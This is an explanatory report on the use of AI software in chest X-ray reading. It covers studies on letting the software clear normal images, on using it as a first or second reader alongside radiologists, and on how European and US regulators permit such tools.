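Gao and colleagues reanalysed part of the data in November 2026. They used readings that 159 radiologists made without the patients' clinical histories, and trained a small neural network to predict how well each of the three options would do on a given X-ray. The network used features of the image as well as the AI's score. They then tested its choices on 65 X-rays that were not used to train it.

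They scored accuracy as 100 minus the error in the estimated probability, measured as in the original experiment. They expressed the cost of a radiologist's time in the same points, so if that cost is 2 points, involving a radiologist is worthwhile only if it improves the score by more than 2.

| Finding and cost of a radiologist's time | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
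| Airspace opacity, free | 4 | 39 | 22 |
| Airspace opacity, 2 points | 30 | 29 | 6 |
| Airspace opacity, 5 points | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Cardiomediastinal abnormality, free | 14 | 4 | 47 |
| Cardiomediastinal abnormality, 2 points | 64 | 0 | 1 |
| Cardiomediastinal abnormality, 5 points | 65 | 0 | 0 |

For airspace opacity, the results mostly agree with those of Agarwal and colleagues. Choosing case by case scored 79.5 when the radiologist's time cost nothing, compared with 77.1 for assisted reading of every X-ray and 69.7 for AI alone. Radiologists read most of the X-rays sent to them without AI, and AI alone took over as their time became more expensive.

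But when Gao and colleagues did not count radiologists' time, AI alone handled only 4 of the 65 X-rays, whereas Agarwal and colleagues left about half of the cases to it even when they weighted a miss very heavily. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues scored probabilities, while Agarwal and colleagues based this calculation on follow-up decisions, and a radiologist can make a probability more accurate without changing the decision.

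For cardiomediastinal abnormality, the network chose assisted reading for 47 of the 65 X-rays. This is weak evidence for assistance, though it seems to contradict the earlier finding that radiologists should rarely read with AI. The resulting score was 76.8, the same as for AI alone, so the radiologists' work on 51 X-rays added no measurable benefit. The test also used a single random split of the patients, with no margins of error, and with 65 X-rays a two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

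### Letting AI clear normal X-rays

Having software clear normal X-rays avoids splitting the findings on one image between the software and a radiologist, because the software handles either the whole X-ray or none of it. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on two weeks of consecutive X-rays from two Dutch hospitals. Three chest radiologists sorted 1,670 X-rays into five categories, from normal to critical. The Lunit software gave each X-ray ten scores from 0 to 100, one for each type of abnormality. The researchers subtracted the highest score from 100 to get a normality score.

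Researchers compared the manufacturer's default threshold with a cautious one, chosen so that 95% of abnormal X-rays would still go to a radiologist.

| What the cleared X-rays showed | Cautious threshold | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing abnormal | 254 | 442 |
| A clinically irrelevant finding | 45 | 202 |
| A clinically relevant finding | 11 | 81 |
| An urgent finding | 4 | 28 |
| A critical finding | 0 | 0 |
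| Total | 314 | 753 |

At the cautious threshold, the software found 53% of the 479 normal X-rays. Clearing them would have cut the number of X-rays to report by 15%, from a total that includes the bedside and children's X-rays the software did not assess. The default threshold would have cut the number by 36%. But 24 of the 439 additional X-rays cleared at this threshold had an urgent finding, or one in 18, compared with one in 79 of those cleared at the cautious threshold.

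The four urgent findings missed at the cautious threshold varied in seriousness. One was a mass at the hilum, confirmed by CT. Another was a small patch of consolidation that no CT confirmed. The third was a nodule that earlier and later CT scans showed to be a harmless lymph node, and the fourth was a suspected scar from old tuberculosis. Schalekamp and colleagues suggest that the software may have missed the mass because it checks for widening only in the upper part of the central chest. If so, a stricter threshold might not have helped, because none of the ten scores was designed to detect a mass at the hilum.

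The researchers chose the cautious threshold using the same X-rays on which they tested it, so it may do worse elsewhere. A Danish study by Plesner and colleagues compared several such thresholds on X-rays from 1,961 patients. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, 1,231 were "remarkable" and 730 were not. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* reports that the software could clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable ones. At the strictest threshold, with a sensitivity of 99.9%, it would correctly clear about 179 X-rays and miss about one remarkable X-ray. At a sensitivity of 98.0%, it would correctly clear about 385 and miss about 25.

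Medical Xpress (2024) describes two critical findings that the software missed only at the 98.0% setting. One was a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining, which the radiologist had reported and followed up with a CT. The other was a catheter that might have entered the wrong vein, which the radiologist had missed too. In a third patient, the software caught enlarged lymph nodes at every setting that the radiologist had missed. An autonomous system could therefore prevent some human errors but also make errors that a radiologist would not.

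*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent British test, a silent trial in which Annalise software ran for a year at five hospital sites without affecting care. The software classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20%) as normal. It was set cautiously, so it flagged 97% of abnormal X-rays (its sensitivity) but classified only 35% of normal ones as normal (its specificity).

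The radiologists' reports disagreed with about 750 of those normal results. Many of the study's disagreements were false, because a language program had mislabelled 412 reports. After excluding these, experts found 31 clinically significant misses, most of them lesions that were subtle or hidden behind other structures.

The patients at risk of a significant miss are those whose X-rays the software clears. Among them, the rate was 31 in 12,422, or about one in 400. Storey and colleagues instead give the rate as a share of all X-rays in the study, which is 0.05%. The one-in-400 rate leaves out disease that both the software and the radiologist missed, since experts reviewed only disagreements. The software would not have added to the harm in those cases, because a radiologist had missed the disease too.

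*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and concluded that this kind of AI is ready for clinical practice. It gives a combined sensitivity of 97.8% and specificity of 94.8%, but the range of uncertainty for specificity is 53.0% to 99.7%. The review also contains at least one mistake. It states that the software in the Dutch study sorted 53% of X-rays by itself, but the software cleared only 19% of them. The 53% was the share of normal X-rays it identified.

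The review's most striking result comes from routine preventive checks in Moscow, where software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays and missed 290 abnormal ones, or about one per 1,100 cleared. However, the review lists no false alarms, which would mean that 45% of the people checked had abnormal X-rays. Vasilev and colleagues themselves put the usual share of abnormal X-rays in such checks at 1–20%, so the reported specificity of 100% is not believable. The lead reviewer also led the Moscow study, and he and several co-authors work for a centre run by the city's health department.

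### AI as the first reader or the last

In some screening programmes, two doctors read every X-ray. Replacing the first doctor with AI is less risky than clearing X-rays automatically, because a radiologist still sees every image. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* tested three research versions of software from one Japanese company on 1,847 X-rays that double reading had marked as suspicious for lung cancer. The human first readers had found 59.3% of the lesions, and the three versions found 62.5%, 65.8% and 77.3%.

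The study gives no alert thresholds, but the developers had trained the versions with different priorities. The least sensitive version had extra training to reduce false alarms, while the most sensitive was trained to detect all kinds of lung opacity. The versions missed 23–38% of the lesions, mainly those that were hard to see. The researchers did not check which lesions were cancer, so it is unknown how serious the misses were. Because the test included only lesions that double reading had found, it could not show whether AI would find cancers that both doctors had missed.

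Even the version of the AI with the fewest false alarms raised 65 per 1,000 normal X-rays, compared with 2 for the first readers. This comparison is unfair to the AI, because the researchers took the normal X-rays from people whom the doctors had already judged normal. The human readers could also compare most X-rays with earlier ones, which the AI could not do. Still, in a programme of 320,000 X-rays, the second reader would have to dismiss at least 20,000 false alarms.

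AI can instead check reports after radiologists finish them. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared its own findings with 25,104 reports from a general hospital and a cancer centre and found 5,289 discrepancies. An outside radiologist reviewed them all in less than five hours and identified 47 clinically relevant findings that the reports had left out, about one for every six minutes of review.

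This arrangement keeps the radiologist's first opinion independent and requires a second look at only a fifth of the X-rays. But the reviewer spent about three seconds on each discrepancy, and so may have dismissed some correct flags along with the false ones. The arrangement also adds work without removing any.

These results don't support handing the whole task to software. In the comparison of seven commercial products described earlier, even the most sensitive one missed more than a fifth of lung cancers. Software can be safe enough to clear the most obviously normal X-rays but a poor substitute for a radiologist on the rest. Rajpurkar is waiting for systems that can handle a senior resident's range of tasks, and told RSNA that they aren't here yet.

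### What regulators allow

Europe already permits AI to issue some reports unsupervised. Besides Oxipit's product for normal chest X-rays, Vara's software received European certification in September 2026 to report normal breast screens in 32 countries without a radiologist, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). Certification covers only a product's stated purpose. The Lunit software in the Dutch study was certified to detect abnormalities, so a hospital could not rely on that certificate to let it report normal X-rays unsupervised. National rules may add conditions, such as the UK's requirement that a person sign each report.

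In the United States, the FDA has mostly approved software that supports a doctor's decision. In September 2026, it cleared one of the first chest X-ray products built on a foundation model, a large network that developers can adapt to many tasks. This product, too, is meant to help doctors detect and locate abnormalities, according to *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026).

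A report-drafting tool from Harrison.ai now has the same breakthrough designation as Aidoc's First Read. The designation does not permit a company to sell the tool or issue reports unsupervised. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Fast-Tracks AI Radiology Report Drafts*, expects radiologists to review such drafts.

### The X-rays that are left

If AI clears normal X-rays, radiologists read fewer images, but a larger share of them show disease. In the Dutch study, the share of X-rays with urgent or critical findings would have risen from 31% to 38%. In the British trial, the share reported as abnormal would have risen from 47% to 57%.

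Clearing a share of the X-rays saves a smaller share of the reading time, because normal X-rays are quicker to read. If each cleared X-ray in the Dutch study would have taken 30 seconds and every other X-ray takes a minute, removing 15% of the X-rays would save only 8% of the reading time. A radiologist who still had to report the same number of X-rays per day would have a heavier workload, even though the department had less to do.

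Dividing the cases has an uncertain effect on accuracy. Vasilev and colleagues argue that reading long runs of normal X-rays makes radiologists more likely to miss disease. If so, giving them a higher share of abnormal X-rays would help. But radiologists may also change how readily they call an X-ray abnormal. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the cases could alter what radiologists expect, but their calculation assumes that radiologists would read the selected cases just as they had read the full mix.

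The radiologist would also learn something from the AI without seeing a score, because the queue contains only X-rays that the software did not clear. In the British trial, 97% of abnormal X-rays and 65% of normal ones stayed in the queue, so knowing only that an X-ray was there would multiply the odds of disease by about 1.5. But the software mostly clears X-rays that would look normal to a radiologist too. An X-ray with a visible shadow would probably have stayed in the queue whether or not the patient was ill, so its presence there adds little evidence of disease beyond the shadow itself. A radiologist who raised every estimate by the same amount would count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists in the experiment did with the AI's scores.

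Hospitals could limit this effect by returning a random sample of cleared X-rays to the queue without marking them. Radiologists would still see some easy cases, and the hospital could measure what the software missed. The sample would have to be large, because at the British rate of one significant miss per 400 cleared X-rays, radiologists would need to read about 4,000 to find ten misses.
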